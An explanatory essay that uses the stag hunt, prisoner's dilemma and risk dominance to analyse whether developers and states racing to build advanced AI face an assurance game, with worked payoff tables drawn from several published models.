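# Why developers who all prefer restraint may still race: equilibrium selection and strategic uncertainty in AI

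## What is an assurance game, and how does it differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, is a situation in which everyone does best if everyone cooperates, but anyone who cooperates alone does worse than if they had not. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It is easy to confuse with the better-known prisoner's dilemma because in both games the players can end up with an outcome that all of them dislike. However, they get there for different reasons, and different changes would get them out.

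The game bears on artificial intelligence because a common complaint is that everyone in the contest to build it would prefer that all of them slow down, but nobody will slow down alone. The players are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and governments, above all those of the United States and China. A simple model gives each player two options, restraint and racing. Restraint means slowing or pausing frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems that anyone can build at the time). Racing means continuing at full speed.

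Restraint can take several forms. A developer could decide to train no model more capable than the ones it has, or finish a model and delay its release. It could also limit its pace, for instance by capping the computing power used for each new model. A government could impose any of these on the companies under its jurisdiction. The forms differ in how much a developer gives up and in how easily a rival can check them. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but outsiders can't see a training run inside a data centre. The simple game leaves out all of this. People also disagree about whether AI development has the payoffs of an assurance game.

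### The hunters

The story behind the game comes from a short passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which he speculates about how early humans lived. Men hunting a deer understood that each had to keep to his post. But if a hare ran past one of them, he chased it "without scruple" and worried little about the deer his companions would lose. Rousseau blames the men's failure to think about tomorrow, not distrust of the other hunters.

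Later writers introduced distrust when they turned the story into a game. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) gave the game simple payoffs. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the other hunter does. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff of the hunter whose choices label the rows, and the second is the other hunter's.

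| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now replace the stag with restraint, the hare with racing, and the numbers with letters.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **Races** | T, S | P, P |

R is what a player gets from mutual restraint, S from restraining alone, T from racing alone, and P from mutual racing. The letters come from work on the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). A game of this form is an assurance game if R is above T, so restraint is the better reply to restraint; P is above S, so racing is the better reply to racing; and R is above P, so both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The payoffs of Skyrms's hunters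 meet all three conditions, with R at 4, T and P both at 3, and S at 0.

(It makes no difference to the type of game that T and P are equal here. A lone hare hunter may do slightly better than two who compete for the same hares, and Skyrms is happy to call that a stag hunt too.)

The standard way to predict play in such a game is to look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter would gain by switching, so that is not an equilibrium. The assurance game therefore has two equilibria, and both players do better in the one where they hunt stag.

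These are the two *pure* equilibria, meaning that each player picks one option. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises with exactly the odds that leave the other indifferent between the two options. If one player's odds change even slightly, the other again has a clear best choice.

### The prisoners

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, an American military think tank, had two colleagues play the game now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made it famous. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

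The payoffs run T above R above P above S. Skyrms uses 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives this table, with silence as restraint and confession as racing:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer might get 4 by racing and 3 by restraining if its rival restrains. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 2 each, though both would get 3 if they restrained. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Mutual restraint isn't one, because either developer could switch to racing and get 4 instead of 3.

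An assurance game results from swapping the 4 and the 3 in that table, so that mutual restraint pays 4 and racing alone pays 3. Mutual racing still pays 2 and is still an equilibrium, and restraining alone still pays 1. The only change is that a player whose rival restrains now prefers to restrain too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would prefer to race.

### Enforcement and assurance

Suppose each player could find out for certain what the other was going to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would race whatever it learned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument for racing requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In the assurance game, a player would restrain if it learned that its rival would restrain, and race if it learned that its rival would race.

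Promises therefore work differently in the two games. Suppose two developers promise each other to hold back. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, each gains 1 by breaking its promise while the other keeps it. Trust makes matters worse, because the more a developer believes its rival's promise, the surer it can be of getting the 4 by cheating. Such a promise needs enforcement, with a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. With the assurance payoffs, a developer that breaks its promise while the other keeps it loses 1, so no penalty is needed. Each side only needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back.

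The assurance game gets its name from Sen's (1967) *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, which compares two many-player games in a study of how much a society should save and invest for the future. As Hammond (2008) recounts in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the first game, which Sen called the isolation paradox, is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate. These players want the same outcome and know how to reach it, but without enough confidence in one another, each one's best choice is not to cooperate.

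Enforcement often turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so assurance games are a problem for enforcers too. Suppose an inspector in the prisoner's dilemma above fines a developer 1.5 if it races while its rival restrains. Racing alone now yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But the fine doesn't help a developer that restrains while its rival races, so mutual racing is still an equilibrium, and each developer is left unsure what the other will do.

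Repetition has the same effect, as Skyrms shows with an example. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1. After each round there is a 60% chance of another, so they can expect to play 2.5 rounds in all. Each player either always races or follows a strategy Skyrms calls Trigger, which is to restrain until the other player races and then race for good. Two Trigger players get 3 a round, for an expected total of 7.5. Two players who always race get 2 a round, for an expected total of 5. When the two strategies meet, the racer gets 4 in the first round and the Trigger player gets 1. Both race after that, which adds an expected 3 for each, so the totals are 7 and 4.

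| | Other plays Trigger | Other always races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Plays Trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **Always races** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

The series is an assurance game because playing Trigger against Trigger yields 7.5 while racing against it yields 7, racing against a racer yields 5 while playing Trigger yields 4, and both players do better when both play Trigger (7.5) than when both race (5). If the chance of another round is below one half, the series stays a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future rounds only exchanges one form of the cooperation problem for another. A player who doubts that the other will play Trigger still does best to race from the start.

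### Harmony and deadlock

The outcomes of the other two games, harmony and deadlock, are easier to explain. In harmony, restraint is a player's best choice whatever the rival does. A developer would be in this position if it thought its next system was so dangerous that building it would be a mistake even with a rival close behind. In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, as two governments would if each expected the gains from fast AI development to outweigh the dangers.

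| Game | Payoffs | Pure equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | mutual racing |
| Assurance game | R > T, P > S, R > P | mutual restraint and mutual racing |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | mutual restraint |
| Deadlock | P > R; typically T > P > R > S | mutual racing |

The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives examples from relations between states. A government of convinced free traders keeps its markets open no matter what other countries do, which is harmony. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred an arms race to arms control, that would have been deadlock, and no amount of diplomacy could have produced a gain for both. (For Oye it is deadlock even if only one of the two sides feels this way.)

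These dull cases matter because an observer sees only what the players do. A race looks the same whether it comes from a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or an assurance game in which the players did not coordinate. Oye advises suspecting deadlock first, by checking that two sides in conflict have a common interest before asking why they failed to act on it. He took the point from Wagner, who argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. People had used both games to argue that states fight because no world authority stands over them, rather than because governments are aggressive. The same temptation exists with AI, where even a developer in deadlock has every reason to say "We would all stop if we could trust each other", because it makes the developer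 look better.

### Two kinds of doubt

If the players are in an assurance game, a hunter at his post may have two different worries. He may be unsure whether the stag will come and whether the hunters can bring it down if they all stay, and he may be unsure whether the others will stay. Game theorists call the second worry strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do. The AI counterpart of the first is doubt about the technology, such as how dangerous advanced systems will be, how soon they will arrive, and whether a slowdown would make them safer.

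The payoffs can account for uncertainty about the technology. If a stag is worth 5 to each hunter and two hunters who both stay catch it four times out of five, then hunting it together is worth 4 to each on average, as in the table at the start of this section. Better knowledge of stags would change that number, but it would not tell either hunter what the other will do, so a hunter could know everything about stags and still go after the hare. Similarly, two developers could trust each other completely and still not know whether their systems are safe. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are linked, because a developer that cannot tell how dangerous its rival thinks the technology is will find it harder to predict what the rival will do.

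Players who all dislike mutual racing may still race because of strategic uncertainty, meaning that each is unsure what the others will do. This uncertainty can remain even after each side learns that the other also prefers mutual restraint. FAO's *Co-ordinated contributions*, a text on cooperation from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, notes that one player may know that the other would prefer joint cooperation and still fear that the other will not cooperate. The fear is reasonable, because the other player may have the same fear. A developer that wants mutual restraint will race if it expects its rival to race, and a rival with the same preference will race if it expects the developer to. These expectations justify each other, so both can race without either being mistaken about what it wants.

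With Skyrms's payoffs, even a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so takes the hare. But the FAO text points out that cooperation can be the better bet even when the probability that the other player will cooperate is well short of 1. How much confidence a player needs depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

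Hunters who have settled on hare can therefore keep hunting it indefinitely, although all of them would be better off hunting stag together. According to Skyrms, to switch to stag, each hunter has to change her beliefs about what the others will do, and standard game theory does not explain how or why she would.

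## Is the race to build advanced AI an assurance game?

Whether the race to build advanced AI is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a developer would still race if it knew that its rivals were holding back. Researchers who have modelled the race mostly agree on this, but they disagree about the payoffs and therefore about which game it is.

### A model with four numbers

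Suppose two developers each choose whether to build advanced AI (racing) or not (restraint). Let q be the probability that advanced AI, once someone builds it, ends in disaster for everyone, for instance because it escapes human control. Each developer gets D in a disaster, W if it wins the race safely, and L if its rival wins safely. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both get 0, so W is positive and D is negative, while L is lower than W.

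If only one developer builds, it wins unless there is a disaster, so its expected payoff is (1−q)W + qD. Its rival's is (1−q)L + qD, because a disaster affects both equally. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows the payoffs of the developer whose choices label the rows.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Restrains** | 0 | (1−q)L + qD |
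| **Races** | (1−q)W + qD | (1−q)(W+L)/2 + qD |

Against a rival that restrains, a developer gets 0 by restraining and (1−q)W + qD by racing. Restraint is better when q|D| is larger than (1−q)W, where |D| is the size of D without its minus sign. Solving for q gives

q > W / (W + |D|)

If a rival races, racing beats restraint by (1−q)(W−L)/2. This is positive unless disaster is certain, so racing is the better reply to racing. An assurance game also requires both developers to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. They do if they prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, because a developer racing alone is sure to finish first, while one racing a rival loses half the time. So the race is an assurance game whenever q is above W/(W+|D|), and below that it is usually a prisoner's dilemma.

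The boundary is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still be in different games. Someone who thinks no victory could compensate for human extinction needs only a small q to prefer mutual restraint. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing in time to save their own life may put W close to |D|, and would then need a much larger q.

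For example, if W is 1, L is −1 and D is −9, the game changes from one type to the other as q rises from 5% to 20%.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Restrain alone (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, racing alone is the best of the four outcomes, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, mutual restraint is the best outcome, but racing is still better than being the only one to show restraint.

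L does not appear in the boundary. This is surprising, because people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma usually start from how terrible it would be if the other side won. But nobody can lose a race that nobody runs, so L has no bearing on what a developer should do when its rival restrains. If L were −10 instead of −1, the game at 20% would still be an assurance game. (A worse defeat does raise the lone-restraint loss, here from 0.8 to 4.4, which affects which of the two equilibria results.)

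### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that the first advanced system decides the outcome, so only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser finishes its system anyway, and that system is just as dangerous, then at a q of 20% two racers face a 36% chance of disaster and each expects −3.24. A developer that restrains while its rival races still expects −2.60, so restraint is now the best choice even against a racing rival, and the game is harmony. With these payoffs the same is true of any q above about 11%, so the game is an assurance game only when q is between 10% and about 11%. If the loser's system is half as dangerous as the winner's, that range extends from 10% to about 22%.

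The loser of the race may also receive some of the benefits. If it received enough to be no worse off than if nobody had built, L would be 0. Two racers would then do better than two restrainers for any q below about 5%, so the game would be a deadlock at those values. The boundary of the assurance game would still be 10%.

Unequal chances of winning don't move that boundary either, because a developer that builds alone wins even if it started far behind. But they do matter when q is low. A developer that would win four races out of five is in deadlock when q is below about 6%, while its weaker rival would still prefer that nobody raced.

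The most questionable assumption is that q is the same whether one developer builds or two. A developer with no rival close behind has time for safety work. Suppose it puts the risk of disaster at 5% if it builds alone and 12% if both race. Racing alone is then worth 0.50, mutual racing −1.08 and restraining alone −1.40. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though the risk from a race is above the 10% boundary, because the boundary applies to the risk from building alone. For the race to be an assurance game, developers must fear the technology even when they are the only ones building it.

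### Frontrunners and laggards

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between two states, one of which may be ahead. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Two are also at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review. It has four parameters:

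- the capability gap, which determines how likely the frontrunner is to win if both states make the same choice
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of an uncontrolled system, as a multiple of the gain from a safe win
- technological uncertainty, or doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence, which makes the result of a race harder to predict

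Each state either pauses, which removes all risk of catastrophe from its own system, or races, which speeds up its development but leaves a 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% figure and defend it with surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as the permanent loss of human control. They also note that median forecasts of extinction are closer to 5%.

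The combinations of stable outcomes define four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. Trust is the assurance game. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The table gives the cost of catastrophe at which each world arises, calculated from the preprint's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low technological uncertainty.

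| World | Two equal states | Frontrunner would win 88% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Subversion | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Between equals, mutual racing remains stable until catastrophe is almost 9 times as bad as a safe win is good. With a clear frontrunner, it stops being stable when catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad. The thresholds differ because cutting corners helps some states more than others. Racing against a pausing rival raises an equal's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but it raises a frontrunner's only from 88% to 97%, which is hardly worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard has more reason to race because its chance rises from 12% to 38%, so catastrophe has to be worse to deter it.

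A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty about the technology. If technological uncertainty doubles, the cost at which two equal states can sustain a mutual pause drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The threshold of 1.6 looks low. With a 15% risk, the simple model would require disaster to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds differ because restraint in the simple model means that nobody builds, which is worth 0. In the preprint, two pausing states both continue more slowly, and each still has an even chance of a perfectly safe win. If a pause removed only part of the risk, the preprint's threshold would be higher.

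### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The two-country model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats restraint as going slower. They wrote it for the Rand Corporation, and their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to get AGI. The first country gets a payoff A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, less than one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

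(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating gains 2. With a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With a cost of 3, the inequality reverses and the game is an assurance game.

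Here the payoff from losing does affect which game it is, because AGI arrives even if both countries hold to the baseline, and each then has an even chance of losing. The worse it is to be second, the larger A − B is, and the greater the risk must be for the game to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. So the common fear of a rival's victory is a good reason to think that an agreement to go slowly is a prisoner's dilemma, but not that an agreement to stop is one.

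Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each and ordinary returns from AI until it arrives. If AGI seems far off, the ordinary returns matter most, and both countries can keep to the baseline if doing so brings higher returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. Companies that sell each new model may find this condition hard to meet. If countries can punish a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently, a distant AGI makes the condition easier to meet, because mutual baseline development then only needs to bring higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

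Root is more pessimistic in a later Rand paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which worsens the rivalry. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help, so its effect depends on what happens in each round. Conditions for cooperation can appear in Root's model only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. In both sets of models, then, a large enough shared risk could turn the race into something other than a prisoner's dilemma.

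### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large shared risk will not stop a race that has begun. He studies two players who decide when to deploy AGI in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hit both players whichever of them caused it, so the loss lowers the payoffs from deploying and waiting equally and cancels out when a player compares them.

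The simple model has the same feature. At a q of 20%, a developer whose rival is racing gets −1.80 by racing and −2.60 by restraining. If D were −900 instead of −9, it would get −180 and −180.8. The difference is 0.8 in both cases, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though the expected result is negative. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because the expected result turns negative for more deployments and players still go ahead with them. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system does affect the choice, so Tan favours legal liability, along with sharing the winner's prize.

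A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding, but Washington and Beijing would build AGI at those odds because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse.

This explains well why a government would race against a rival it expects to race, but it does not show that the government would race against a rival that had stopped. Suppose that a government thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, so that L and D are both −9, and puts q at 50%, with W still at 1. If its rival races, it gets −6.5 by racing and −9 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets −4 by racing and 0 by holding back. So even a government this afraid of defeat is in an assurance game.

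Tan distinguishes his result from that of Abraham and colleagues, whose countries choose before the race begins, while his players take the rival's acceleration as given. His finding that the size of the disaster cancels out therefore describes the mutual-racing equilibrium of an assurance game as seen by a player already in it. The finding also assumes that the second player's racing adds no risk, and if it does add risk, the size of the disaster matters again.

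### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a US race to superintelligence using its supporters' assumptions. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, racing creates three dangers.

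The first danger is war. An AI system that could defeat a nuclear power would have to make nuclear retaliation useless, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system is also more dangerous on these assumptions, because a system that could overwhelm the world's armies could overwhelm its makers too. It is also more likely, because rivals would have no time to catch up only if capability jumped very fast, which would also leave little time to develop methods of control. Lastly, success would give the few people in charge of the system the means to stage a coup at home.

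Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. In the simple model, their argument amounts to a higher q and a lower W, because some of the dangers remain even for a state that wins. The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains, as electricity did. That person doesn't accept the assumptions from which Katzke and Futerman derive the dangers, and may see the race as ordinary economic competition.

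Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But the 20% is an estimate of what China will do, and if the United States thought it was 5%, it would do better to hold back.

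In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to advocates of racing, then revise its payoffs one at a time.

| Revision | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
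| Winning brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | borderline |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | assurance game |

In the second row, a mutual race is worth less because racing leaves less time for safety research and for laws and institutions to adapt, and it raises the risk of nuclear war. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because the worse outcome doesn't give either side a reason to hold back.

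The third row, which matters more, reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that the first developer of AGI would dominate the others. It might need a very long lead to do so, and rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. By the same reasoning, defeat should be less frightening, but they leave the payoff from restraining alone at 0. If it rose above 1, the final game would be harmony. The last row adds the benefits of cooperation, such as a lower risk of war. They warn against putting much weight on anything but the order of the numbers, but in the last two rows that order depends on how much a payoff changes. If cooperation added nothing, the matrix would stay on the borderline.

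They take no position on the question that divides them from Tan, which is whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races helps convince its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. Tan's result applies to the extent that they were wrong or the situation has changed since.

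### The payoffs that leaders perceive

None of these authors can measure W, L or D, and a leader's choice depends on what the leader believes their values are. For Abraham and colleagues, which of their two games applies depends on whether the United States and China share the assessment that the risks exceed the first-mover advantage.

Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the government safety institutes that followed. But the White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, which suggests a high W or a low q. Their evidence also shows only general alarm. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement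 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but a person could sign that with a q of 1% or 30%, however much they wanted to win.

Leaders may also disagree about the danger, a case that the Rand model and the preprint leave for future work. Take the payoffs of the simple model, with W at 1, L at −1 and D at −9, and suppose that one developer puts q at 5% and the other at 20%. The first is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever its rival does. The second would gladly restrain if the first did, but it knows that the first will not, so it races too, even though it has the preferences of an assurance game. More evidence of danger would change the outcome only if it raised the first developer's estimate of q above 10%.

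## How sure must a developer be of its rivals before it holds back?

In an assurance game, a developer does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. The payoffs determine how high that probability must be.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability p and race with probability 1−p. In the letters of the general payoff table, restraint is then worth pR + (1−p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1−p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

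p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is what the developer gains by restraining rather than racing if its rival restrains. P − S is its lone-restraint loss, which is what it loses by restraining rather than racing if its rival races. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is a best choice:

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

A developer should restrain if its confidence that its rivals will restrain is above p*, and race if it is below. At exactly p* the two choices are worth the same, so p* is also the probability with which each player restrains in the game's third equilibrium, where players randomise.

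In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who chooses the stag over a hare gains 1 if the other hunter also chooses the stag (4 instead of 3) and loses 3 if the other doesn't (0 instead of 3). He does better on average with the stag only if the chance that the other chooses it is above 3/(1+3), or 75%. This threshold depends only on the gain and the loss. If he got 2 more whenever the other hunter chased a hare, whatever he did himself, the threshold would still be 75%, even though two hare hunters would now get 5 each, more than the 4 each from sharing a stag.

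### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a procedure that picks one equilibrium in any game. One of the two ways they compared equilibria was payoff dominance, in which one equilibrium dominates another if every player is better off in it. In an assurance game, mutual restraint always payoff-dominates mutual racing, since the payoff from mutual restraint (R) is higher than the payoff from mutual racing (P).

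Risk dominance addresses what a player should do when unsure which equilibrium the other player has in mind. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. When p is 50%, the inequality above becomes R − T > P − S, which is true exactly when p* is below 50%. So mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the confidence threshold p* is below 50%, and mutual racing is if it is above 50%.

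Payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria in the stag hunt that van Damme (2002) uses to explain them in *Strategic Equilibrium*. Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the other player is more than two thirds likely to hunt stag. Both hunting stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and both hunting hare is the risk-dominant one.

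Harsanyi and Selten arrived at even odds as the dividing line by asking what players would expect if they knew that one of the two equilibria would be played but not which. Each hunter first supposes that the other already knows which it is. He assigns some probability to its being the stag equilibrium, and hunts stag if that probability is above two thirds. The other hunter can't see this probability, so he treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and concludes that the first will hunt stag with a probability of one third. Both reason this way, and one third is less than two thirds, so both hunt hare. For any threshold p*, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1−p* that the other player restrains, which is enough to justify restraint only if p* is below one half.

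They also derived risk dominance from four requirements for comparing two equilibria in a game of this size:

- The comparison always names a winner or declares a tie.
- If the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria, it declares a tie.
- It depends only on which choice is best for each player given each belief about the other.
- If an equilibrium becomes more attractive to one player and nothing else changes, it keeps any win it had and wins any tie.

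Risk dominance is the only comparison that meets all four requirements. Payoff dominance fails the third in the example of the hunter with the extra 2. The extra 2 changed which equilibrium was payoff-dominant, but it didn't change his best choice given each belief.

### The threshold in the AI race

In the simple payoff model of the AI race, nobody gets anything if nobody builds, so R is 0. The two differences are then

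R − T = q|D| − (1−q)W

P − S = (1−q)(W − L)/2

Suppose that W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and the probability of disaster, q, is 15%. A developer whose rival restrains gets 0 by restraining and −0.50 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −2.20 by restraining and −1.35 by racing. Restraining is therefore better by 0.50 if the rival restrains and worse by 0.85 if the rival races, so the threshold is 0.85/(0.50 + 0.85), or 63%. The table gives the threshold for other values of q and L. These are calculations from the model, not estimates of what any real developer believes.

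| Probability of disaster (q) | L = −1 | L = −5 | L = −9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% | 38% |

Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium above a q of 10% in every column, but the value of q at which it becomes risk-dominant depends on L. It is 18% if L is −1, 31% if L is −5, and 40% if L is −9. In general, mutual restraint is risk-dominant when

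q > (3W − L) / (3W − L + 2|D|)

So the cost of being the only one to restrain doesn't remove the cooperative equilibrium, but it does raise the confidence that developers need to reach it. This is where the fear of a rival's victory comes back in, because at a q of 15% it moves the threshold from 63% to 89%. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction would then need to be almost certain of its rival before it held back. (If it also cared very little about winning compared with either of those, mutual restraint would be risk-dominant once q was above one third.)

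Making defeat less terrible can lower the threshold as much as making people more alarmed about the technology. With q at 15% and L at −9, the threshold is 89%. Doubling q lowers it to 64%, while keeping q at 15% and raising L to −1 lowers it to 63%.

Tan's result about shared catastrophes holds only if the developer is all but certain that its rival will race. The size of the disaster, D, affects R − T but not the loss from lone restraint, so it drops out only when the rival is sure to race. If q is 20% and L is −1, changing D from −9 to −900 lowers the threshold from 44% to 0.4%. A developer that gave its rival even a 1% chance of holding back would then do better to hold back itself.

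Two assumptions make the thresholds in the table high. One is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser also finishes its system, and that system is half as dangerous as the winner's, the threshold at a q of 20% and an L of −1 falls from 44% to 7%. The other assumption is that a race is no more dangerous than a lone project. If the risk is 15% when one developer builds alone but 20% when two race, the threshold is 44%, compared with 63% if the risk is 15% either way. Dropping either assumption means that joining a race makes a disaster more likely, so a developer gains less by joining.

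### Other payoffs and unequal rivals

The same formula applies to the payoffs in the earlier games.

| Game | Gain if the rival restrains (R − T) | Lone-restraint loss (P − S) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final matrix | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Abraham and colleagues' model, with a cost of 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |

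The order of the payoffs is enough to show that a game is an assurance game, but the threshold depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. An illustrative matrix therefore can't show how much trust the players would need, so the top two rows don't show that trust should come easily.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the threshold is the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), divided by the shared cost c. Going slowly together is an equilibrium if c exceeds the gain, and risk-dominant if c is more than twice the gain.

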